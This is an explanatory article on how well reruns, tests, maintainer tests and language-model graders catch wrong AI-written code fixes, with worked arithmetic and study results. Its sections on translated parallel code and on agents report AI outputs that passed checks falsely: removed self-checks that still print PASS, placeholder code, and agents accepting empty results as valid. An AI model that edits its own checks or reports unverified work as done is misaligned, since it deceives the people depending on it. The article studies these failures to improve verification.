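# How reliable are automatic checks of AI-written code fixes? Reruns, tests and language-model graders

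## What an automatic check of a fix can and cannot show

Automated program repair is software that corrects defects in other software. It predates language models, but most current tools use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write the fix. The fix may be wrong, so the tool needs to check it. It can run the program again, run a set of tests, or use another model to grade the new code. These checks cost little and need no human reviewer, but they can accept a wrong fix or reject a good one.

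A small invented bug shows how easily a wrong fix gets through. An online shop prints the average customer rating on each product's page, using this Python function:

```python
def average_rating(product):
    ratings = load_ratings(product)
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

No buyer has rated a certain kettle yet. Its list of ratings is empty, the function divides by zero, and the page crashes. The shop's developers want unrated products to carry the words "no ratings yet", which the page prints whenever the function returns `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. Consider three fixes:

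- The None fix returns `None` whenever the list is empty, as the developers want.
- The zero fix returns 0 whenever the list is empty. The page loads and gives the kettle zero stars, as if every buyer had hated it.
- The kettle fix returns `None` if the product is this kettle and changes nothing else. Every other unrated product still crashes the page.

A simple check reruns the program on the reported input, the kettle, and looks for a crash. It accepts all three versions because none of them crashes. Trying a second unrated product, such as a toaster, exposes the kettle fix. Even ten thousand more products would not expose the zero fix, because it never crashes on any of them. To catch it, the check needs the right answer as well as more inputs.

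### The repair loop

A repair loop is a program that asks a language model for a fix, checks it, and asks again with the check's output until the check passes or a budget runs out. In its plainest form it works like this:

1. The loop sends the model the code and a description of the failure, such as an error message or a user's report.
2. The model returns a changed version of the code.
3. The loop applies the change to a copy of the program and runs the check.
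4. If the check passes, the loop stops and hands over the fix.
5. If the check fails, the loop adds the error output to its next request and returns to step 2.

*Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2025) describes a more elaborate version, which starts with a model-written fix and a model-written test. The loop runs the test on the old code, where it should fail, and on the new code, where it should pass. If either result differs from what is expected, a model reads the logs of both runs and chooses whether to revise the fix or the test. The loop ends when both results are as expected, or after 15 rounds. Agents, meaning language models that work in steps with tools such as a shell and a file editor, often follow the same cycle without being told to.

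The stopping rule in step 4 strongly affects the result. If the model offers the zero fix first and the check tests only for a crash, the loop stops without prompting the model for a better fix.

### Oracles, plausible fixes and correct fixes

Software testers use the word oracle for whatever decides whether a program's behaviour is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a function D that takes a record *a* of a test (what the tester did to the program and what came out) and returns true or false. The function is partial, so it has no verdict for some tests. They compare D with an imaginary perfect oracle G, the ground truth, which nobody has outside trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) implies G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) implies D(a)).

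In their scheme, checking for a crash is an implicit oracle, because a crash is a fault in almost any program and no specification is needed to establish that. In the shop, this check correctly accepts the None fix's run on the kettle, but it also accepts the zero fix's run, so it is not sound. A more demanding oracle needs a source for the expected answer. The source may be a formal specification, the documentation, or an earlier version of the program. If none of these is available, it has to be a person who knows what users expect. The difficulty of finding such a source is called the oracle problem.

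Tests that take their expected outputs from the earlier, buggy version of a program can protect what already worked, but they can also require the bug's wrong output. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, gives an example from an older tool that generated extra tests to guide its repairs. The extra tests reduced new breakage in 16 of 19 relevant cases. They did almost nothing for fixes that had only partly removed the original bug, where two cases improved and two got worse.

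Researchers call a fix plausible if it passes the check in use, and correct if it removes the defect and keeps the behaviour the maintainers intend. All three fixes in the shop are plausible under the crash check, but only one is correct. Plausibility depends on the check, so if the toaster is added to it, the kettle fix is no longer plausible, even though its code is the same.

Real patches go wrong in much the same way as the zero fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes one for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with real coordinates raised an error about imaginary ones. The safety check relied on a function that extracts the imaginary part of a number, and Python treated the function's result as true whatever the input. The developers' fix tests whether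 the imaginary part is zero. The patch from a coding agent called CodeStory skips the safety check whenever evaluation is off, so it lets imaginary coordinates through. It still passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects.

A patch can also close a security hole but silently break something else. *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (Camporese and Massacci, 2025) lists such patches separately as "security-fixing" and reserves "correct" for patches that behave like the developer's own fix.

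### Why passing runs cannot prove a fix right

If the oracle is trustworthy, one failing run shows that the fix is wrong, but a passing run rules out only one way it could be wrong. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gave the best-known statement of this point, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, an easy case for an oracle because everyone agrees what the product should be. The circuit has 2^54 possible inputs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years.

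Tests can prove a function correct when it has few possible inputs, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. A function that takes a single byte has 256 possible inputs, and running all of them proves it correct if the right outputs are known, though few functions that need repair have so few inputs.

*Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) explains why more testing sometimes cannot show which of two repair techniques is better. Suppose each technique picks one fix per bug, and many of those fixes pass every test but have had no human review, so nobody knows whether they are correct. More testing can show that such a fix is wrong, but not that it is right. If the two techniques would tie with all of these unknown fixes counted as wrong, more testing therefore cannot show which is better. In one such comparison, three test campaigns used 34.7 hours of machine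 time without deciding the result. A re-run of copies of the developers' own fixes settled it in 0.8 hours because it supplied evidence that some fixes were right.

### Counting a check's errors

A check can accept or reject, and a fix can be correct or wrong, which gives four outcomes.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct fix | true positive | false negative |
| Wrong fix | false positive | true negative |

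Three rates follow from the counts in these cells:

- false-positive rate = false positives / all wrong fixes
- false-negative rate = false negatives / all correct fixes
- false discovery rate = false positives / all accepted fixes

The false-positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to mix up, and they can lie far apart. Someone who uses a repair loop sees only the fixes that passed, so what that person experiences is the false discovery rate. (Many papers report precision, which is one minus the false discovery rate, and recall, which is one minus the false-negative rate.)

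Getting from one rate to the other takes one more number, p, the share of correct fixes among all the fixes that reach the check. Let s be the share of correct fixes that the check accepts and f the false-positive rate. Then a share ps of all fixes is correct and accepted, a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted, and

false discovery rate = (1 − p)f / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a check accepts every correct fix (s = 1) and one in five wrong fixes (f = 0.2). On fairly easy bugs, where the model gets half its fixes right (p = 0.5), the check accepts all 50 correct fixes out of 100 and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so 10 of the 60 accepted fixes, or 17%, are wrong. On harder bugs, where p = 0.1, the same check accepts all 10 correct fixes and 18 of the 90 wrong ones, so 18 of the 28 accepted fixes, or 64%, are wrong. To keep the false discovery rate at 5%, the check would need a false-positive rate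 of no more than about 5.3% on the easier bugs and about 0.6% on the harder ones.

Rejecting correct fixes also raises the false discovery rate. If the same check rejected half the correct fixes (s = 0.5), the rate on the easier bugs would rise from 17% to 29%, because fewer correct fixes would be left among the accepted ones. A filter can therefore be too inaccurate to be worth using. *Using ML filters to help automated vulnerability repairs* (Camporese and Massacci, 2025) derives bounds on the precision and recall that a machine-learning filter needs to be useful when run before ordinary tests.

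The arithmetic above holds s and f fixed while the bugs get harder. That is probably too optimistic, since hard bugs may lead to subtler mistakes. Repeated attempts add a further complication, because each new wrong fix could also pass. There is some direct evidence that error rates measured on one set of patches don't hold on another. Wu and colleagues report a retest of nine patch-correctness checkers on 1,988 plausible patches, only 83 of which were labelled correct. The checkers that relied on similarity or on learning from past examples did worse on this mix, and those that ran the code rejected some valid fixes when the edits were complex.

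### The judgement behind the numbers

To compute any of these rates, a researcher first has to sort the fixes into correct and wrong. No ground truth is available for this, so researchers use a reference standard, a better but still fallible judgement. Nafis lists the usual grounds for that judgement: the fix matches the developer's own, it fails a test, or a person has reviewed it.

A check that requires a patch's text to be identical to the developers' fix will reject some correct patches. In one set of 177 correct patches that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 differed in their code from the developers' versions, so such a check would have failed about a quarter of them. Human reviewers don't always agree either. When 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five opinions on each, all five agreed on only 118. Existing datasets also contain wrong labels. Newly generated tests raised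 16 alarms among 257 patches labelled "correct", and inspection showed that ten of the labels were wrong and six of the alarms were false.

Tests can be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes unit tests so specific that they could reject correct fixes. The system that runs the tests can also fail. Nafis measured this using exact copies of the developer's fix, which language models often produce. Such a copy must pass if the fix lies within the code the model replaced. In one archive of results on Java bugs, however, 33.5% of GPT-4's copies were recorded as failures, compared with 2.5% of copies from RepairLLaMA, a model specialised for repair, on the same bugs. Nafis re-ran 80 failing copies from the archive. Of these, 71 gave a pass or fail result, and 68 of those passed. A comparison of the two models on that archive would have counted many of the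 test system's errors against GPT-4.

Errors in the reference standard can make a perfect check look bad. Suppose 50 of 100 fixes are correct, but the reference standard mislabels 5 of those 50 as wrong. A perfect check accepts all 50. A researcher comparing it with the reference standard would then count 5 false positives among the 55 fixes labeled wrong, and report a false-positive rate of 9%.

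### Repair before language models

Long before language models could write code fixes, repair tools generated patches until one passed the tests. GenProg, a much-studied tool for C programs, deleted statements or copied them from elsewhere in the same program, scored each variant by the tests it passed, recombined the better ones, and stopped when a variant passed every test or time ran out. Most early evaluations then judged the patches by the same tests that had guided the search. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues judged them by different tests. They started with 998 buggy versions of six very short C programs, written as homework for a first-year university course, and ran GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, on the versions that failed the instructor's tests. They then ran the patches that passed on a second, independently made set of tests.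 The median patch passed 75% of the second set; the means were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. When a program had already passed most of its tests before repair, the tools were as likely to break a test in the second set as to fix one. The students' own fixes were also too narrowly fitted to the tests, and Ahmed and Shinnar found the same fault in language models' fixes ten years later.

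GenProg's record on larger programs looked much better, with reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind that figure. Only 110 were plausible, meaning that they gave the right output on the tests used to accept them, and only 5 were correct, which left 2 of the 105 defects repaired. The false discovery rate was therefore 99% for the checks as GenProg had run them, and 95% even among the plausible patches. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only for exit code 0, which conventionally signals that a program finished without error. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting code or inserting an early return or exit. One group of patches removed a faulty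 overflow check from libtiff and so reopened an old security hole. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, for instance by making a function return 0 at once, much like the zero fix in the shop. Kali produced correct patches for 3 defects, one more than GenProg. They also repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches, all of them wrong, and after they added two more tests it found none. One likely reason is that GenProg's edits could seldom express a correct patch. For 20 defects, a later tool could express a correct patch, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches.

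## Rerunning the program and looking for one expected result

The simplest check builds the repaired program, runs it on the input that used to fail, and accepts the fix if the program finishes cleanly and prints no complaint. Most of the libtiff test scripts behind GenProg's inflated record did even less, since they ignored the printed output. For the shop, the whole check fits on one line of shell script:

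```sh
python show_page.py kettle > page.txt && ! grep -q FAIL page.txt
```

The first half of the line runs the program and saves what it prints. The second half searches the saved text for the word FAIL. The line succeeds only if the program exits with code zero and the word is absent.

An exit code is a number that a program returns to the operating system when it ends, and any value other than zero signals failure. Python returns a nonzero code when an error goes uncaught, so the crash on the kettle's empty list fails the check. If the code catches the error, prints a message and continues to the end, the exit code is zero. Some languages rely more on the programmer to make sure an error produces a nonzero code. *RSE of a Quantum Transport Code and its Effects* (2026) describes a test in the Fortran library libNEGF that tried to open a file that did not exist, printed an error message,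 and exited with code zero. The developers discovered the broken test only after they changed how the library stops on errors.

The search for FAIL is useful only if the program checks its own results. Many numerical programs do this by computing the answer a second time with a slow, simple method, comparing the two, and printing PASS or FAIL. (A crude search can also reject a good program, for instance one that prints "FAILED: 0".)

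A passing rerun shows that the code builds and that one run on one input ended without an admitted error. It leaves a good deal open:

- Other inputs may still fail, as they do with the kettle fix.
- The program may print a wrong value without complaint, as the zero fix does.
- The program may have skipped the work. A function that returns before it loads any ratings cannot crash on them.
- The fix may have deleted the self-check, in which case the word FAIL can never appear.
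- The result may vary between runs, and the one run may have been lucky.

Agents can make the same mistake when they judge their own work. In *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce physics papers, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote scripts for an electrodynamics task that finished without error but produced no data. In such cases, agents typically accepted the result as valid.

### A measurement on translated parallel code

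Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *More with Less*, measured how many wrong programs pass this check. They studied translation between programming systems, not bug repair, but their translator is a repair loop. The original program also serves as a reference, because it already does what the translated one should do.

The experiment used 30 kernels, which are small, computation-heavy programs, from a public collection called HeCBench. They cover tasks such as sorting, hashing, image processing and physical simulation. The models translated them in six directions between three ways of programming parallel hardware: CUDA, Nvidia's system for its own graphics processors; OpenMP, which adds directives to ordinary C++ code; and SYCL, a C++ standard for processors from different makers. Six kernels had no OpenMP version to translate from, which left 168 translations. Three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash,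 GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.7-Code) each did all 168 in two systems, the paper's own and an earlier one called LASSI. Nine of the 1,008 runs produced nothing, leaving 999 translated programs.

In the authors' system, each run of a compiled translation leads to one of four actions:

| What happens | What the loop does |
| --- | --- |
| Nonzero exit code | Asks the model to repair a crash or a synchronization error |
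| Exit code zero, FAIL in the output | Asks the model to repair the numerical logic |
| No result within 120 seconds | Shrinks the numeric inputs and runs the program again |
| Exit code zero, no FAIL in the output | Accepts the translation and stops |

Compilation errors have separate repair prompts, and the loop allows up to nine repairs in total. The system labels an accepted translation "equivalent", which is too strong because the rule does not compare the translation's numbers with the original program's. The rule for slow programs weakens the check slightly further, because the system can accept a translation on a smaller problem than the one the loop first set.

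After the loops ended, Shen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash review the 999 programs from both systems. The model received each program's complete source code and execution output, and returned a pass or fail with a confidence score. They instructed it to require that the program really carry out the computation, to distrust a printed PASS without consistent results to support it, and to allow small floating-point differences. It was to fail any program whose output was empty, truncated or otherwise unverifiable.

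The rerun had accepted 700 of the 999 programs. The review rejected 117 of those and agreed with all 299 of the rerun's rejections. If the review was right every time, the same 117 programs yield three quite different percentages:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted but wrong, as a share of all programs | 117 / 999 | 11.7% |
| False discovery rate | 117 / 700 | 16.7% |
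| False-positive rate | 117 / (117 + 299) | 28.1% |

The paper gives the 11.7%, but a user of the loop would find one delivered translation in six wrong.

The paper's counts also allow a comparison of the two systems:

| System | Accepted by rerun | Of these, rejected by review | False discovery rate | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and colleagues' own | 440 | 60 | 13.6% | 48.4% |
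| LASSI | 260 | 57 | 21.9% | 19.5% |

The acceptance rule was the same for both systems, but its false-positive rate was more than twice as high on the newer system's programs. This is probably because the newer system repaired most of the failures the rerun could detect, so a larger share of the wrong programs that remained were ones that passed it. The newer system's users were still better off, because far more of its translations were right. The 28% therefore applies only to the programs left after these two systems had finished repairing, and is not a fixed property of the rerun.

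The weak check also exaggerated the difference between models. In the newer system, DeepSeek's translations led GLM's by ten percentage points under the rerun (88.7% against 78.6%), but by only three after the review (71.4% against 68.5%).

### How the wrong translations passed

Shen and colleagues sorted the 117 programs into eight groups, with an example for all but the last.

| Way of escape | Programs | Example |
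| --- | --- | --- |
| Placeholder code | 31 | The kernel fills its output with zeros and computes nothing |
| Numerical error | 28 | An image program is off by as much as 255 in each color channel |
| Self-check skipped | 25 | The program prints PASS, but the comparison with the reference is gone |
| Wrong parameter | 12 | The code fixes a constant at 0.3 where the test supplies 0.001 |
| Indexing, buffer or memory error | 9 | The code ignores the color channel, and the typical error is about 61,000 |
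| Random-number error | 4 | Each thread gets a random seed, where each element should have one |
| Kernel never ran | 2 | The program reports its computing time as "not a number" |
| Other | 6 | |

The all-zero program passed because the rule only tested for a failure word, and there was none. LASSI produced the program by translating a kernel called `contract` from CUDA to OpenMP. It built, ran and exited with code zero, but all its checksums were zero. A checksum is a single number computed from the whole output, and comparing it with the original program's would probably have exposed the fault immediately.

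The skipped self-checks are harder to catch because the printed output was misleading. In a kernel called `pointwise`, the translated program no longer compared its result with a reference but still printed PASS, so even a stricter rule that required PASS would have accepted it. The model may not have intended to cheat, since a translator may drop the comparison as code outside the main computation. Either way, the loop let the model rewrite the program and its self-check together, so the check was no longer independent of the code it was supposed to test. Keeping the comparison in a separate file that the model cannot edit would prevent this.

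Placeholders, skipped self-checks and kernels that never ran account for 58 of the 117 programs. Most of the others did the computation but got wrong results. Comparing their output with the original program's should catch many of both kinds, if the output includes the computed values and the comparison allows for rounding.

### How far to trust the second review

No person decided the final labels in this study. In the 117 cases, two fallible checks gave different results, and the reviewer was a language model that had also written a third of the code.

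DeepSeek's review does not seem to have been biased toward its own translations. It rejected 61 of the 259 accepted programs that DeepSeek had written (24%) and 56 of the 441 by the other two models (13%). This is weak evidence, because DeepSeek's translations may have been worse, and a review biased toward them could still have rejected more of them.

Some of the 117 may be correct, because the reviewer had to fail any program whose output it could not verify, and a correct program can print too little to verify. The perfect agreement on the 299 rejected programs should also carry less weight, because the reviewer had to treat explicit failure messages as decisive. For many of those programs, the two checks applied much the same rule.

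The reviewer may also have missed errors among the 583 programs it passed. Its median confidence score was 0.95, but nobody compared its scores with known answers. In *MintEval* (2026), a benchmark of trading programs, a different model judge passed every program it assessed, including 175 that ran but implemented the wrong behavior. That judge read only the instruction and the code, whereas Shen and colleagues' reviewer also had the program's output, so the comparison is rough. The false discovery rate would fall from 16.7% to 12.4% if 30 of the 117 rejections were mistaken, or rise to 21% if the reviewer had instead missed 30 wrong programs.

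Studies that use no model as judge give similar figures. In *HPC-Bench*, Cui, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked three models to make numerical kernels run faster, with no repair loop, and compared each new program's output with the original's, allowing for rounding. Among the programs that ran and produced output that could be compared, results were wrong for 11% of ordinary single-threaded programs (268 of 2,390), 20% of OpenMP programs (412 of 2,108) and 35% of CUDA programs (140 of 396).

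*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) used a repair loop. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, three times each. The loop allowed up to three attempts per program and returned error messages when a program failed to run or printed the wrong format. All 90 final programs ran, but 21 (23%) disagreed with answers computed beforehand from saved official data. In 15 of the 21, the first fault was in the result's shape or unit. The other six selected the wrong data or computed wrong values.

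These tasks have different standards of correctness, so I would not average their results, but a false discovery rate of one in six is well within their range.

### Running the program more than once

Some faults appear only in some runs, for example when two threads finish in an unexpected order, a network request arrives late, or a random number takes a rare value. Developers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code.

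Repetition helps with these faults, and the arithmetic is simple. If a fault appears in a share q of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − q)^n

A fault that appears in 20% of runs has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of appearing at least once in ten runs. It takes 14 runs to raise that chance above 95%.

Rerunning the program can also mislead when the original bug is intermittent. If the bug shows up in 20% of runs, a patch that has no effect on it passes a single rerun 80% of the time and passes all ten of ten reruns 11% of the time.

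Real intermittent faults often appear in far fewer than one run in five. In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) ran the tests of Qiskit's core library 10,000 times for each of 23 releases and found 62 flaky tests, with a median failure probability of 0.0009. Ten runs would have less than a 1% chance of catching a fault that rare, and a 95% chance would take about 3,300 runs. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier study of conventional software, in which 10 reruns found about 26% of the flaky tests, 100 found 45% and 1,000 found 67%. Few repair loops could run every candidate fix that many times.

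The formula also assumes that q stays the same, but q depends on the machine. In *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026) ran 137 Python tests that other researchers had identified as flaky, 100 times each, on their own computers. Only 49 both passed and failed. One of the others was a timer test that sleeps for a second and requires the measured time to be within 10 milliseconds of that. It passed all 100 runs on an idle machine but failed 6 out of 100 when Leal and colleagues put the processor under heavy load. Another hundred runs on the idle machine would probably not have revealed that the test was flaky.

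Across all 137 tests, however, adding load made little difference, because most of the flakiness that reappeared came from randomness and network behavior. Running the tests 100 times under load exposed 51 flaky tests, compared with 49 from plain repetition.

Rerunning a program on the same input doesn't help find a fault that appears only on a different input, like the one in the kettle fix, or a wrong answer that is always the same. The all-zero translation would produce zeros on every run, and the program without its self-check would print PASS every time. With a fixed budget, testing ten different inputs is therefore usually more useful than running one input ten times, unless there is some reason to suspect that the fault depends on timing or randomness.

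### Rerunning with and without the fix

A passing rerun has another weakness: the failure may have gone away for a reason unrelated to the fix. Perhaps the test server had stopped, or the check ran the wrong copy of the program. A two-sided rerun guards against this with three steps:

1. Run the original program. The failure must occur.
2. Apply the fix and run the program again. The failure must be gone.
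3. Remove the fix and run it once more. The failure must return.

The loop that Ahmed and Shinnar describe already requires a test to fail on the old code and pass on the new. The third step adds evidence that nothing else changed between those two runs. If the test server stops after step 1, for example, the failure does not return in step 3, and the check rejects the fix.

An intermittent bug needs repeated runs at every step. If the bug appears 20% of the time and each step uses one run, a perfect fix would pass only 4% of the time, because the bug has to appear in both step 1 and step 3. A change that does nothing would pass 3.2% of the time, so a pass would be almost no evidence that the fix works. If each step uses 21 runs and counts the bug as present when it appears at least once, the perfect fix passes 98% of the time and the useless change about 1%.

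Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, built this check into a prototype that finds and repairs security flaws. The check's failing input is an exploit input, which triggers the flaw. They tested the repair stage on 23 flaws for which the prototype already had a working exploit input. It produced a patch for each, and all 23 passed the two-sided check. The patches were small, with a median of eight changed lines, and 21 changed only one file.

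The paper argues that the third step keeps a broken build from passing as a fix. This holds if something other than the patch broke the build. But if the patch broke it, removing the patch restores both the build and the flaw, so all three steps give the required results. A patch that disables the whole feature also passes all three steps. A two-sided rerun therefore needs a separate check that the patched program still builds and does its ordinary work. In the shop example, the zero fix and the kettle fix both pass all three steps because each stops the crash on the kettle.

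Wu, Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that the check does not establish that a repair is complete, that it leaves other behavior intact, or that maintainers would accept it. The sample is also narrow, with 11 of the 23 flaws in one independent project, OpenAI's Python library, and the other 12 in two exercise programs. The outcomes come from the repair agent's own transcript, and the researchers did not rerun the patches themselves. This matters because the paper's table of scan results lists no finding in OpenAI's library with runtime evidence, which is hard to reconcile with 11 working exploits. Even if all 23 results are accurate, they can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, because nobody determined which patches were wrong.

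## Rerunning the exploit after a security patch

Three other studies from 2026 went further than Wu, Eykholt and colleagues by checking whether patches that stop an exploit input are also correct. Between a third and a half of those patches failed these stricter tests.

The usual check of a security patch has four steps, though some tools leave out the last:

1. Apply the patch and build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds memory checks and stops the program with a report when it touches memory it should not.
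2. Run the program on the exploit input.
3. Reject the patch if the program crashes or the sanitizer reports an error.
4. Run the project's existing tests, and reject the patch if it breaks any of them.

The sanitizer matters because a C or C++ program can read past the end of its data without crashing. The exit code doesn't reliably show whether a patch worked, since a good patch often makes the program reject a malicious file with an error message and a nonzero code. For this reason, Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, wrote their exploit scripts to fail only on a crash caused by the flaw itself.

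*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 repair tools whose developers checked patches by running the program. Five tools were checked with the exploit input alone, and the other eight with the existing tests as well. According to the paper, no recent repair system had been evaluated with maintainer tests, which a project's developers add along with their own fix.

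### Blocking one path to a flaw

An exploit input shows one way to trigger a flaw, but there may be many others. A program often creates a bad value in one function and crashes on it in another, several calls later. The sanitizer's report lists the functions that were active when the program crashed (the crash stack), so it points to where the program used the bad value. A guard there stops this exploit, but not other inputs that carry the bad value elsewhere or inputs that produce wrong results without crashing.

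Agents tend to patch near the crash even when the maintainers did not. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, on the 300 flaws of an older benchmark, SEC-bench. SEC-bench checks only the exploit input, and Codex passed on 97.3% of the flaws. Of its patches, 81% changed a function on the crash stack. The maintainers had fixed 92 of the flaws elsewhere, but 64% of Codex's patches for those flaws still changed a function on the stack. Such a patch can be perfectly good, but rerunning the exploit input alone can't show whether it repairs the flaw or only guards against the crash.

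### The PHP range() flaw

In the programming language PHP, the function `range()` builds a list that runs from one value to another. `range('A', 'E')` gives five letters, and `range(1, 3)` gives three whole numbers. If either end is a floating-point number, the result is a list of floating-point numbers (Banyard, 2023, *Define proper semantics for range() function*).

To choose between letters and numbers, PHP gives each argument a type code. A whole number has code 4, a floating-point number 5 and a string 6. A string that holds a single digit, such as `'0'`, gets code 7 inside this function, because it could be either a character or a number. In simplified form, the code then read:

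```c
if (start_type >= STRING || end_type >= STRING) {
    if (start_type + end_type < 2 * STRING) {
        goto numbers;
    }
    /* read both arguments as strings */
}
```

The inner condition should catch every call in which one argument is not a string. Adding the codes usually works, but it fails when one code is 5 and the other is 7.

| Call | Sum of codes | PHP treats the arguments as | Right? |
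| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `range('A', 'E')` | 6 + 6 = 12 | strings | yes |
| `range(9, '0')` | 4 + 7 = 11 | numbers | yes |
| `range(9.9, 'A')` | 5 + 6 = 11 | numbers | yes |
| `range(9.9, '0')` | 5 + 7 = 12 | strings | no |

In the last call PHP takes the stored bits of 9.9 for the memory address of a string, tries to read from it, and crashes. (Both Yu and colleagues and Le and colleagues describe the second argument as an array, whose usual code is also 7. But Banyard's redesign made PHP 8.3 reject arrays in this function, and the PHP 8.3.3 release notes, which Linux Compatible reprinted, name `range(9.9, '0')` as the crashing call.)

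The maintainers replaced the sum with a direct question about each argument:

```c
if (start_type < STRING || end_type < STRING)
```

Because 5 is less than 6, the call now takes the numeric path. Just before PHP reads the strings, a repair tool's patch added a check that throws an error if either argument is not a string. The patch did not change the faulty sum.

Neither patched version crashes on the exploit input, so both pass the replay. Both also pass PHP's roughly 18,700 existing tests. The tool's new check throws an error only on calls that the faulty condition sends down the wrong path, and all of those calls crashed before the fix. A test suite that passed before the fix cannot contain any of them, so a much larger suite of the same kind would also have missed the difference.

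The maintainer test calls `range(9.9, '0')` and compares the printed result with a stored list of ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. With the maintainers' fix, PHP prints exactly that list. With the tool's patch, it stops with the error "Argument #1 ($start) must be a valid string", and the test fails. The test's advantage over the exploit, even when both use the same input, is that it includes the right answer. The crash check in the shop also had no right answer to compare against when it accepted the zero fix.

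Maintainers usually get this answer by running the exploit input on their repaired program and recording what happens. The form of the test depends on the project. For HDF5, a library for scientific data files, the test calls the library's functions in order and checks each return value, including the failure code expected from the call that used to crash. For the Python interpreter, the test is a Python script that checks that `sys.remote_exec(0, None)`, which once crashed the interpreter, now raises a `TypeError`.

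### A guard in the wrong half of mruby

The tool in the PHP example patched the right function, but Shen, Li and colleagues describe an agent's patch for mruby, a small implementation of the language Ruby, that was in the wrong half of the program. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022), the entry for the flaw at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10 and lists execution of an attacker's code as a possible result.

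mruby's compiler translates a script into bytecode, which a virtual machine then runs. The compiler passes up to 14 arguments to a function one by one, and packs 15 or more into an array. For one form of assignment, it compared the number of arguments with the wrong constant, so it did not pack 15 arguments into an array. Because the count was 15, the virtual machine treated the first argument as the array and read memory out of bounds.

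The maintainers corrected the compiler, whereas the agent added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the first argument is an array. This stops the reported exploit, which assigns to part of a string, but a similar assignment to part of an array still reads out of bounds. The check also doesn't help if the first argument happens to be an array, because the virtual machine then unpacks it as if it were the whole argument list, and the script continues with the wrong data and no error message.

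### PVBench: how many accepted patches fail the maintainer tests

Yu and colleagues built PVBench, a collection of 209 flaws from 20 open-source C and C++ projects, including PHP, the Python interpreter and Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. Each flaw comes with an exploit input, the project's existing tests and at least one maintainer test. They left out fixes that also added a feature, because the maintainer test might then check for the new feature.

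Three repair tools, each run with two models, made five attempts at every flaw, for a total of 6,270. Of these attempts, 2,952 produced a patch that stopped the exploit and passed the existing tests, but 1,250 of those patches failed the maintainer tests.

| Tool and model | Accepted by exploit and old tests | Of these, failed maintainer tests | False discovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 350 | 40.1% |
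| PatchAgent, GPT-4.1 | 798 | 333 | 41.7% |
| San2Patch, Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 215 | 49.8% |
| San2Patch, GPT-4.1 | 396 | 191 | 48.2% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 98 | 32.3% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4.1 | 150 | 63 | 42.0% |
| All | 2,952 | 1,250 | 42.3% |

Measured against the maintainer tests, the usual check has a false-positive rate of at least 27%. It accepted 1,250 wrong patches. The rate is lowest if all 3,318 unsuccessful attempts also produced wrong patches, which would bring the total to 4,568.

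The errors were unevenly spread across the flaws. For 65 flaws, every accepted patch also passed the maintainer tests. Another 71 had some accepted patches that passed and some that failed, and 14 had no accepted patch. For 59 others, every accepted patch failed the maintainer tests, whichever tool or model had written it. For these flaws, a passing check was misleading, and agreement between several tools would have been equally so.

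Both models date from 2025, and newer ones write better patches. Public flaws like these may also make the check look better than it is. A model may have seen the maintainers' fix in its training data, and a remembered fix is more likely to be right than a new one. Shen, Li and colleagues compared agents' patches on SEC-bench with the historical fixes and found that 22% to 28% were close copies, depending on the agent.

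### PatchBench: more exploit inputs and a comparison of outputs

To make copying less useful, Shen, Li and colleagues moved old flaws into the newest version of each project where they could still exist, then rewrote the surrounding code. Their benchmark, PatchBench, has 213 such tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. The share of close copies fell to between 0% and 1.4% for the three agents they measured. They also chose only flaws whose historical fix is in code outside the crash stack, and prepared a reference patch for each by hand.

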